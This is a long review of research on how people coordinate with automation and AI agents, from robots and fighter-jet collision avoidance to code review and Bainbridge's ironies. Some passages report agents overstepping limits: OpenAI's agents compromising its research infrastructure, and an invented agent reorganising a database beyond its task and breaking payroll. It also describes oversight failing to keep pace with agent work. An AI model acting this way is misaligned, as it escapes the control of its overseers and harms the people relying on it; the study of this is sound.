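The team's records suggest that it won partly by recovering from mistakes. During the five hose runs, the operator used about 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed to complete their task, but the team recovered every time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach that position. The remaining 1% controlled individual joints, and without them the team would have failed three of the five runs.

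DARPA restricted communication with the robots to encourage teams to make them more autonomous. IHMC accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that its operator could do more. The result is a good reason not to assume that a robot will perform better if it needs less help.

IHMC's win is weaker evidence for coactive design itself. The account comes from the winning team, which may also have had better engineers, better walking software or a more skilful operator. Nobody tested the same team and robot with a different design method. IHMC also came second in both of the later rounds, which used real robots, so its first result probably wasn't luck, but a talented team would tend to do well each time whatever its method.

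The competition also didn't test the hardest part of supervising automation, which is staying ready to intervene when the machine rarely fails. IHMC's operator worked with the robot throughout each 30-minute run and corrected it often, whereas an airline pilot may watch an autopilot work correctly for months before she needs to intervene. A method that helps an alert operator work with an unreliable robot may help much less when the machine nearly always works and the operator is bored.

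### Automation that stops fighters from hitting the ground

Some automation in everyday use works very well with people who are not paying attention to it or are even unconscious. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is meant to protect pilots who fly a working aircraft towards the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have blacked out in a hard turn.

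The aircraft carries a digital map of the terrain. Its computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The system does nothing until the safe margin between that path and the ground is almost gone, then flies the manoeuvre.

A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, and pulling n times the force of gravity, loses about

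v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

before it levels out, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 600 knots (309 metres a second), in a 50-degree dive with a 5 g pull, that comes to

309² × 0.357 / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 870 metres, or about 2,850 feet.

The aircraft also loses nearly 800 feet for every second it spends rolling upright first. A system that reacted only to height would therefore act too late in a steep dive, or constantly interrupt pilots flying low on purpose.

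Interruptions were a serious concern, because fighter pilots often have to fly low and would switch off a system that kept taking control. The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second was that it stay out of the pilot's way, and the third was that it prevent collisions. They set it to act later than a competent pilot would, so a pilot who is in control should rarely encounter it. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as the system gets closer to taking over. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, or hold down a switch on the control stick to stop the system from acting.

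In 2016, a student pilot blacked out over Arizona and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. In 2019 the official count was seven aircraft and eight pilots saved (some F-16s have two seats), and later counts are higher. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, so some cases must be less certain than others. But there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from the ground.

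Much of this success comes from the narrowness of the task. Pilots almost always want to avoid hitting a mountain, so there are no goals to negotiate. Mountains don't move, and the system needs only one manoeuvre, which takes seconds. It doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted, because the right response is the same. An unconscious pilot can't coordinate, so in that situation the system removes the need for coordination.

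But MCAS also had a narrow task, and it helped cause two airliner crashes. By contrast, pilots who fly with Auto GCAS know it exists, can see when it is about to act and can easily override it. Its designers also studied when pilots would normally pull up by themselves. They built a reasonable guess about pilots' intentions into its timing, so the system doesn't need to work them out in flight. A narrow task makes such a guess possible but doesn't ensure that it is a good one.

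### Tool or teammate?

None of this requires anyone to call Auto GCAS a teammate, and some researchers think the word does harm. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that human teams depend on members who share goals, understand each other's thinking and put the team's interests before their own. A robot has no interests of its own, so people who hear it called a teammate may expect things it can't provide, and lose trust in it when it doesn't provide them. Groom and Nass thought designers should focus on making robots that complement people rather than copy a human team member.

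The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has made a similar case for building powerful tools. He worries that designers who picture a teammate will copy human speech and behaviour instead of giving users better controls. He also worries about responsibility. If a tool injures someone, we ask who made it and who was using it, but calling the machine a teammate suggests that it could take some of the blame.

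One reply, which Klein and colleagues also give, is that designers can call a machine a "team member" without meaning it literally. Coactive design supports this. Johnson and colleagues started from a theory of human teamwork and ended up with an on-screen hose that the operator could drag and an arm that changed colour. Shneiderman could have asked for the same features in a good tool, and when both sides would build the same thing, they disagree mostly about what to call it.

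They disagree more seriously about how much initiative a machine should take. The tool view works best when an alert person is in charge, and it is harder to apply to Auto GCAS, which can take the controls from an unconscious pilot. We could still call Auto GCAS a safety device, like a fuse, because it has one job and fixed limits. That description would be less convincing for a machine that planned a mission and objected to changes.

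In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) defend the more ambitious view that AI researchers should build "teaming competence" into intelligent systems. They present it as a guide to which AI capabilities to build, and how, rather than as an extra capability. Groom and Nass's objection still applies to how people describe the result. Users need to know that a machine can be much better at working with people without sharing their interests.

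### What researchers now mean by a team

The word "team" is now used loosely enough to cover both sides of the dispute. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched for experiments on "human-AI teams" and classified them using categories from research on human teams. At one stage, they dropped 111 of 252 papers because those papers used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing how the two worked together.

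They ended up with 54 experiments, 42 of which fell into five types:

| Type | How it works | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One AI advises one person, who makes the final decision | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work closely together | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI have different roles and need each other to finish | 6 |
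| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI share the same role | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members share the same role | 3 |

In the most common type of experiment, software typically suggests what an image shows and a person accepts or rejects the suggestion. The person could do the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli found it hard to explain how the AI in these experiments was more than a tool.

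Some of the other types also fit the usual definition of a human-AI team poorly. That definition requires the members to have different and complementary abilities, but in the last two types they do the same job. Excluding those two types and the assistants would remove 25 of the 54 experiments.

One of the two researchers classified the studies, and the pair searched only for "human-AI team" and close variants, so studies of "human-autonomy teams" could look different. Their warning is still sensible, because a finding about sharing leadership with an AI in a football video game may not apply to someone checking an AI's suggestions one at a time.

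Another way to decide whether a machine is a team member is to ask the people who work with it. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for this in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The first, based on joint activity theory, measures perceived cooperativity, meaning how well a partner seems to cooperate during a single task. A typical item asks whether the partner made clear what it wanted to achieve. The second measures teaming perception, the feeling of being part of a team in which both partners contribute and support each other.

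They tried both questionnaires on 94 students playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It demands a lot of coordination because players can't see their own cards and have to rely on limited hints from each other. Every student played two games with another person, two with a program that followed rules drawn from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

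| Partner | Average cooperativity rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 |
| Program that had learned to play | 2.4 |

The gap between the rule-based program and the human partners was surprisingly small, and much smaller than the gap between the two programs. Players apparently cared less about whether their partner was human than about whether its moves made sense to them. Before filling in the questionnaires, the students learned what kind of partner they had played with, so some may have rated the programs lower because they were programs.

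A good rating doesn't necessarily mean good coordination, though. Attig and colleagues also gave the cooperativity questionnaire to 133 drivers who used Tesla's route and charging planner, but left out the teaming questionnaire because the planner didn't have enough agency to count as a partner. A system can therefore get a cooperativity score without counting as a partner. The scores also correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence, at 0.84 for human partners and 0.67 for the program that had learned to play. Students may have rated that program as uncooperative partly because it played badly with them.

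## Do AI systems that converse and learn coordinate better with people?

The programs that played Hanabi could communicate only through the hints that the game allows. A language model, which learns to use ordinary language from huge amounts of text, can announce a plan, answer questions about it, and take instructions that its designers never thought of. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, that let it work through a long task by itself.

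A machine that can converse should help with several of the ten challenges. After the runway change in the altitude-limit experiment, a pilot could have told such a machine to keep the old limits, without working out how to re-enter them. Pilots could also ask the machine Wiener's questions directly.

People would still have to decide whether to believe the system's answers. The mode label on a flight display comes directly from the setting that controls the aircraft. A language model writes a description of what it is doing the same way it writes any other text, so the description can be fluent but wrong. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, warn that coherent wording can hide weak evidence.

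People also disagree about what they want from such a partner. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* About half rated the qualities they wanted in a human colleague, and the rest rated the same qualities in an AI. Respondents disagreed over whether an AI should take the initiative or be responsible for the outcome of its work. A team can't expect a machine to keep to anything like the Basic Compact until its human members have settled these questions.

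### A puzzle for a person and a machine

When two people build common ground, they settle on short names for things, ask fewer questions as they go on, and say more when they can't see each other's work. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) turns these patterns into a test for human-machine pairs.

One partner, the Helper, sees an arrangement of four patterned tiles. The other, the Worker, has 24 tiles, many of them similar, and must copy the arrangement from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four more. The same tiles reappear in new arrangements, so a pair that has agreed on what "the spiral" means has less to explain each time.

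Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The person was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the rest. Half the Helpers also received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. The researchers counted correct solutions, words and messages, and tracked what each partner called the tiles. They used another language model to sort the messages into four types: presenting a tile, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding, and accepting.

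| What pairs of people usually do | What people did with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Make fewer errors when the Helper can see the board | The same |
| Improve from one puzzle to the next | No significant improvement |
| Develop a shared vocabulary | The shared vocabulary stayed small and shrank |
| Ask and correct more when the Helper can't see the board | Asked and corrected less |

A view of the board clearly affected the number of correct solutions (p < 0.001). In half the pairs in this study, the machine needed to see what the person was doing, whereas the experiments on transparency tested whether people should see more of what a machine is doing.

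The last row of the table is the most worrying, because questions and corrections matter most when partners can't see each other's work. In the message logs, one person asked whether a tile was right, and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile. Another person told it to turn a cream tile by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking questions because asking didn't help.

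People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 kept writing full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when a person would have shortened them to "the checkerboard". People also picked up the identification numbers it used for the tiles. The numbers were precise, but people had to remember them or look them up.

So GPT-4.1 produced fluent talk but rather little common ground. The evidence is thin. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and no pairs of people did the puzzle on the same software, so the comparison is with older experiments, in many of which the partners spoke aloud. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, and Poelitz and colleagues expect other models to behave differently.

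Better training may fix part of the problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wu and others in which collaboration improved after researchers adapted language models to do more to build common ground. But people contribute to the problem too. In a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was a machine.

### When the plan changes

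The goal of a five-minute puzzle stays the same, but at work people change their minds over weeks, and an agent may change its plan while nobody is watching.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, report on two research teams and their own group. One team, which analysed biological data, had an agent ask structured questions one at a time before it wrote any code. The members often answered together, and once three people gave three different answers to the same question, which exposed a disagreement that the team could then settle.

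However, the reasons behind the team's decisions often got lost because much of the discussion never reached the files the agents read. When one specialist passed an agent's analysis to another specialist, the files showed what the agent had done but often not why.

The researchers' own group used agents that worked from files recording the group's goals, but the files often weren't updated when the group's thinking changed in meetings. The agents therefore risked pursuing goals that no longer applied, whereas the flight computer in the altitude-limit experiment deleted limits that still applied. The group also stored transcripts of 186 meetings, but with so much material it was hard to know what an agent was drawing on.

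Keeping more records won't necessarily help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others, in which giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run but generally no more successful. Lindley and colleagues suggest checking that everyone's understanding is still current before any step that would be hard to undo. They haven't tested this advice, and their three small cases show how partners' understandings diverge, but not how often.

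Lou and colleagues consider what happens when a person's understanding of an agent's plan becomes out of date. Their paper is theoretical and illustrates the problem with an invented example. A manager asks an agent to speed up a slow report. Partway through, the agent decides that the best solution is to reorganise the company's database. Each step makes sense, the report runs quickly, and the manager approves the work. The next morning, the payroll program fails because it depended on the old database.

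The manager knew the goal and saw the result, but she didn't know the plan had changed. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling", in which people and an agent share an accurate picture of the task, but the people have lost effective control over how the agent works. It resembles an automation surprise caused by a mode change, except that a pilot can in principle learn all of an airliner's limited number of modes, while nobody can list in advance every plan an agent might adopt.

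An agent may also respond differently to the same request from one job to the next if a company has updated its language model or added to its memory, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Learning can help coordination because the agent remembers corrections, but continual changes also make the agent harder to predict.

Lou and colleagues recommend making the agent stop for permission at certain points, such as before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly, or hands work to another system. In the example, it would have had to ask before touching the database. This rule is sensible if the agent stops rarely enough for people to think about each request. Lou and colleagues also propose measuring whether the person and the agent expect the same things to happen. A researcher could pause the work, ask each of them what the agent will do next and what it will sacrifice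 if two goals conflict, and compare the answers.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

A person and a machine that coordinate imperfectly can still do better together than the person would alone. It is harder for them to beat whichever of the two is better alone, which was Woods's standard in 1985.

Suppose an inspector has to judge whether each of 100 parts is sound or faulty. She gets 70 right on her own, and software gets 90 right on its own. When she sees the software's answers before deciding, she accepts 81 of the 90 right ones and overrules 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, which is 15 more than she gets alone but 5 fewer than the software gets alone.

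She corrected four mistakes but threw away nine right answers. To beat the software, she has to correct more than she throws away. If the software is right on a proportion r of occasions, this means that

(1 − r) × (wrong answers overruled) > r × (right answers overruled),

where the terms in words are proportions. With software that is right 90% of the time, an inspector who catches every mistake can still afford to overrule only one in nine of its right answers. If it is right 99% of the time, she can afford to overrule only one in 99. So as the software improves, it becomes harder for a person to add anything by checking each answer.

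Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 comparisons in total. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

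The losses came in tasks where a decision had to be made, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, gave significantly better results. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two to begin with, but tended to fall short of the AI when the AI was better, as in the inspector's case. Presumably people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to overrule it.

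These experiments are a baseline for older kinds of AI. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have involved an AI that discussed its answers. Conversation might help people to overrule the AI when it is wrong. But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it is now more often the better partner, and combinations of people and AI did badly when the AI was better.

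Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence on the easier comparison, between people working with AI and people working alone. In software development, the results vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI made programmers 21–56% faster at isolated tasks. It also cites a 2025 study by Becker, Rush and colleagues, in which experienced programmers working on open-source software were 19% slower with AI than without it.

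A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes developers submitted rose by about 12% when they started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. This suggests that short experiments may underestimate what people and AI can achieve together, although the developers chose when to adopt AI and the models improved during those months.

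These studies don't show whether developers and AI together do better than either would alone, because none of them had the AI do the same work by itself. In a 2025 paper that Poelitz and colleagues cite, Berger and others argue that people and AI will do so only if the people can learn from the outcomes of their decisions. That fits the ship-steering experiment, in which feedback seemed to teach students more about when to trust Caskade than its confidence ratings did.

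### How often people have to step in

Records of when people step in give a rough idea of how well an agent would do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the tasks that the company's researchers used agents for by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

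That figure is easy to misinterpret. A researcher might intervene to correct an agent that has gone wrong, or because she has had a better idea. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed because nobody intervened. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the ones that people find hardest to supervise. OpenAI was also measuring its own product.

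At the least, the figure shows that the researchers could redirect these agents during long tasks and still get a good result, as IHMC's operator did in the robotics competition. If supervisors intervened less often, that would be good news about the agents, but it would put the supervisors in the position of airline pilots, who rarely have to step in.

OpenAI's researchers already have more agent work than they can watch. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who only watched her agents could follow less than a third of what they did. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

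In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to train agents, then restored it with much tighter restrictions and expanded its monitoring. As Boeing had done with MCAS, OpenAI relied partly on limiting what the automation could do.

### Does checking keep pace?

People can also check an agent's work after it finishes. Software companies normally have one developer review another's changes before adding them to the shared program, and these reviews leave a detailed record of how much checking takes place.

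The company that He and colleagues studied set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes per engineer. By April 2026 it had nearly done so, and AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
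|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unchecked work because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes before the increase, 11 had no human review. If we apply the later percentages to 310 changes, 99 have none. The number with a written comment also rises, from 39 to 65, so people did more checking than before, but it didn't keep pace with the number of changes.

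A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have looked at it carefully, since some changes have nothing wrong with them. The company also saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. But reversals are a crude measure, because they miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have done the job well enough, or the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to.

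For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational company. Those who used AI to help with reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't. AI may still help, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use it.

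Some of the answers concern coordination between people. 44% of reviewers agreed that authors now discussed the design of changes with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Reviewers also complained that some authors took too little responsibility for what they submitted. A reviewer who asks why a piece of code works as it does may find that the author never knew. An AI can therefore work well with the person who uses it and still weaken the common ground between that person and their colleagues.

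Half of the reviewers also found code review less valuable than before for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed. That could become a problem for supervision if developers learn to recognise bad code partly by reviewing code.

On the other hand, 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards bigger questions, such as what a change was for and how it was designed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI had dealt with the small mistakes. The reviewers thought AI helped most when their organisation gave them time and support for reviewing, and when code authors and software tools did more checking before a review was requested. Only 9% of the invited developers took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

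### From offices to cockpits

All of these results come from puzzles, software development and office work. None of the studies involved a pilot or a control-room operator using a language model, and Lindley and colleagues caution that their findings may not transfer to other fields.

The figures on reviewing probably apply least well to other settings. A developer reviews a stream of separate changes, most of which can wait until the next day and many of which the company can undo. An airline crew supervises one aircraft and can't pause it. A control room where several agents ran different parts of a plant would be more like the software company, except that the plant would keep running while the operators caught up.

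OpenAI's intervention rate doesn't transfer well to aviation either, because a regulator would be unlikely to approve an autopilot that needed help on half of its long flights. These studies provide little evidence about supervising a machine that almost never needs help.

The weaknesses seen in the puzzle experiment are more relevant, because they don't depend on the volume of work or on a deadline. An assistant that ignored a question or lost track of a correction would be more dangerous during a landing approach than in a tile game. Pilots already repeat a controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch misunderstandings, and designers could require a language model to do the same. The repetition would show that the model had received the right words, but the crew would still need to check that it had set the right altitude.

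Conversation also takes time. The Strasbourg descent lasted 47 seconds, enough for fewer than 120 words at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, and the crew would have needed some of that time to recover. They would also have had to ask the right question, and only one of the 12 pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator recognized that the mode was wrong. A language model could have named the mode in a few words, but for the other 11 pilots it would probably have had to do so without being asked.

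## Is there a reason in principle why the gap could not be closed?

One could object that a better machine would have prevented any of the failures described so far. An argument that the gap is permanent therefore has to apply to machines that nobody has built yet. Researchers have proposed several arguments that cover such machines, but most address what closing the gap would require rather than whether it can be closed.

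### The hardest work with the least practice

The best-known argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The rest includes taking over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine running.
3. People keep a skill only by using it.
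4. Automation takes away the routine work in which operators used theirs.

The operator's remaining job therefore gets harder while she gets worse at it.

Bainbridge was thinking mainly of industrial plants. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may be no better than a beginner, and when the process starts to swing, she can't tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own clumsy control. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

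The evidence that automation erodes skills is so far only correlational, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). In one study it cites, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who presumably make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft.

A 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues gives a better idea of how skills fade. People practised holding a model plane on target, and those who came back one or two years later did worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is quick enough for a refresher course, but the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes.

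Employers can give operators back the practice that automation takes away. Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators would get the least experience at work. This is a trade-off, since somebody has to pay for the practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation doesn't necessarily remove the difficulties, and that solving them may take more ingenuity than the automation did.

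Bainbridge went further on monitoring, citing laboratory studies in which people couldn't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. But how much people miss depends a lot on the signal. In a 1963 experiment by Loeb and Binford, people listening for 100 minutes missed about 70% of sounds that were barely louder than the background noise, but only about 1% when the sounds were slightly louder than that. A good alarm can therefore take over much of the monitoring. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working, though technicians can at least test it on a schedule.

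The harder problem is checking a computer that was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor of such a system "has been given an impossible task," because she can't redo its calculations in real time. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if her judgement wasn't good enough for the job in the first place, it's unclear why it should override the computer's.

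This does show that a person can't check every step of a superior machine in real time. But a person can often check a result without knowing how to produce it. A pilot can see that a route runs into a mountain even if she couldn't have worked out the most efficient route herself. This limit matters most when people can't tell good decisions from bad ones until it is too late.

### Reliable machines and unready people

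In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the engineer Mica Endsley turned the worry about takeovers into a general rule she called the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on or to be able to take over.

The reasoning is that people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, so they know less about the situation when it does. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley added that people are poor judges of how much they know. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated only weakly with their measured awareness. An operator who has lost track of a process may therefore see no reason to look more closely.

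In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), Endsley said the conundrum would hold "in many applications", and only as long as success required people to oversee the system and intervene. She expects designers to resist this trend, and she proposed remedies including better displays and automation that adjusts how much it does. The evidence on control rooms does not establish how strong the trend is among professionals. De Winter and colleagues mention driving studies in which automation improved people's awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive and can use their spare capacity to look around.

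The conundrum also applies to people who watch a machine, but designers can give them a different job. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the steering wheel. The driver feels the automation's steering as a gentle force and can push against it without switching the automation off. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road, while those who had shared control stayed in their lane.

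Shared control, however, gives the driver much less relief. She has to keep her hands on the wheel, and the improvement in ordinary driving is small. In one simulator study of a narrow road, drivers were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. The conundrum is therefore also a trade-off, because a designer can keep people ready to take over by giving up some of what made automation attractive.

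### Fewer failures, worse recoveries

Even if Endsley is right that people recover less often from failures of reliable machines, the machines may still be safer. The number of losses depends on how often the automation fails and how often people rescue the situation:

losses = failure rate × share of failures not recovered

Suppose an airline's automation fails on 1 flight in 1,000, and the crew recovers 90% of the time. These invented figures show what might happen as the automation improves:

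| Automation | Failures | Recovered | Losses per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10 |
| Better | 1 in 3,000 | 60% | About 13 |
| Much better | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 6 |

The first improvement makes flying more dangerous because failures fall to a third of their starting level, but the share that crews don't recover from quadruples. With the best automation, crews recover from the smallest share of failures, but losses are still lower than at the start. A coordination gap can therefore persist, or even widen, while the system gets safer.

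Crews originally failed to recover from 10% of the automation's failures, and they can't do worse than 100%. So if those failures become more than ten times rarer, losses must fall even if crews never recover. If the original crews had recovered from 99% of failures, failures would have to become more than a hundred times rarer to guarantee this. It is therefore hardest to show that better automation makes up for worse recoveries where people are already very good at recovering, as airline pilots seem to be.

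A falling recovery rate also doesn't prove that people have become less ready. The original automation fails 100 times in 100,000 flights, and crews recover from 90 of those failures. Suppose engineers eliminate 67 of the easy failures, all of which crews would have recovered from. Crews then recover from 23 of the remaining 33 and fail to recover from the same 10 as before. Their recovery rate has dropped from 90% to about 70%, even though they are as good as they were.

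De Winter, who took the side of automation in the 2022 paper, published a similar calculation using a simulator experiment on swerving around a pedestrian. He assumed that the automation would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. The expected number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies was 10 if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control with the driver and pushed hard on the wheel, and 228 if it pushed gently. The result depends on the assumed 99%, and a sudden swerve is the kind of task that gives a person the least time to help. Even so, keeping a driver involved can cause more deaths than it prevents.

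### A long record of the same problems

The problems also keep turning up, which is further evidence that they are permanent. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to find where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. *Ironies of Generative AI* describes people losing productivity when they use AI for tasks such as programming and writing, and treats this as another case of the same ironies. Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand and work with the automation.

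De Winter objects that human factors researchers concentrate on the harm automation does and neglect the lives it saves. His objection applies to the accident count, which leaves out the accidents automation prevented. The count also doesn't show that recoveries became less likely as equipment became more reliable. But he is disputing the overall judgment of automation, and the pilots in those 26 accidents were still confused, however many other flights automation saved. The record shows that these problems are persistent, but it doesn't show whether a future design could end them.

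### New work in place of the old

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked an assumption behind much of the design work. In 1951, Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Such lists later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who follows such a list gives each job to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it.

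This works only if moving one job leaves the others as they were. Dekker and Woods argued that it doesn't, because automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Somebody has to set up the machine, keep track of it and fit their own work around it. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

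But the new work can also be lighter than the old. In a later study, Ephrath and Laurence Young found that people controlled a single quantity better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) points out that designers can automate some tasks without overtly affecting the operator. Stability control in a car is a plausible example.

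The critique of substitution is a good reason to distrust the lists, because it shows that designers can't remove the need for coordination just by dividing up the work. It doesn't establish whether people and machines can meet that need. Dekker and Woods seem to think that people and machines can at least coordinate better, since they wanted designers to ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

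### Would better feedback be enough?

Norman's earlier answer was that automation caused trouble because it gave people too little information about what it was doing. His best evidence was the Cape Cod crash, in which the first officer lost track of his captain's condition although automation played no part.

The crash shows that coordination can break down without automation, but not that good feedback would prevent every breakdown with it. Norman said that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting more and more for a lopsided aircraft. But the next problem would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and nobody knew how to write a program that would notice them all. Such a program would have to monitor its own monitoring, and then report the problem as tactfully as a colleague would.

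People remember information better when they have had to think about it, so Bainbridge also speculated that an operator might learn less about a plant from a display that made everything easy to take in. The best display for routine work could then be the wrong one for teaching the operator what to know in an emergency. A designer could presumably add training to make up for this.

Norman later became more pessimistic about automation that does nearly the whole job. In an essay on self-driving cars, he argued that this kind is the most dangerous because the person supervising it becomes complacent. He thought it was a mistake to rely on a trained driver being ready to take over. His argument is very close to Endsley's conundrum, though he had done more than anyone to defend better design as the solution. His case for feedback shows that designers can narrow the gap, but it leaves open whether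 they can close it for machines that hardly ever need help.

### Limits that a machine cannot recognise

Woods's later work contains the argument that comes closest to proving impossibility. It runs roughly like this:

1. Any machine can handle only a limited range of situations.
2. The world changes, so it will sometimes produce a situation outside that range.
3. The machine's ability to notice this has limits of its own.
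4. It will therefore sometimes go beyond its limits without recognising that it has, and somebody else will have to notice.

The third step makes the argument hard to escape. A designer can add a second system to detect situations the first can't handle, but the second will also have situations it can't handle. Norman's autopilot that monitors its own monitoring has the same problem, as does Bainbridge's alarm.

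The argument also applies to machine learning. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes distribution shift, in which a system meets data that differ fundamentally from the data it learned from. For example, a system trained on clear roads may misread a flooded one and still produce an answer. Although the paper notes that newer AI models can do some tasks they were never trained on, their wider range is still limited.

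Designers also disagree about how a machine should behave near the limits of what it can handle. Endsley wants intelligent systems to recognise their limits and then "perform gracefully". Bainbridge opposed gradual decline because it hides the failure from the operator, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Air France 447's autopilot failed obviously, but the crew still couldn't work out what to do.

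If we accept the steps, no machine can handle every possible situation without help. This limit is fairly weak for our purposes because it leaves open how often a machine would need help. A task can be so narrow that the machine almost never would, as with the F-16's ground collision system.

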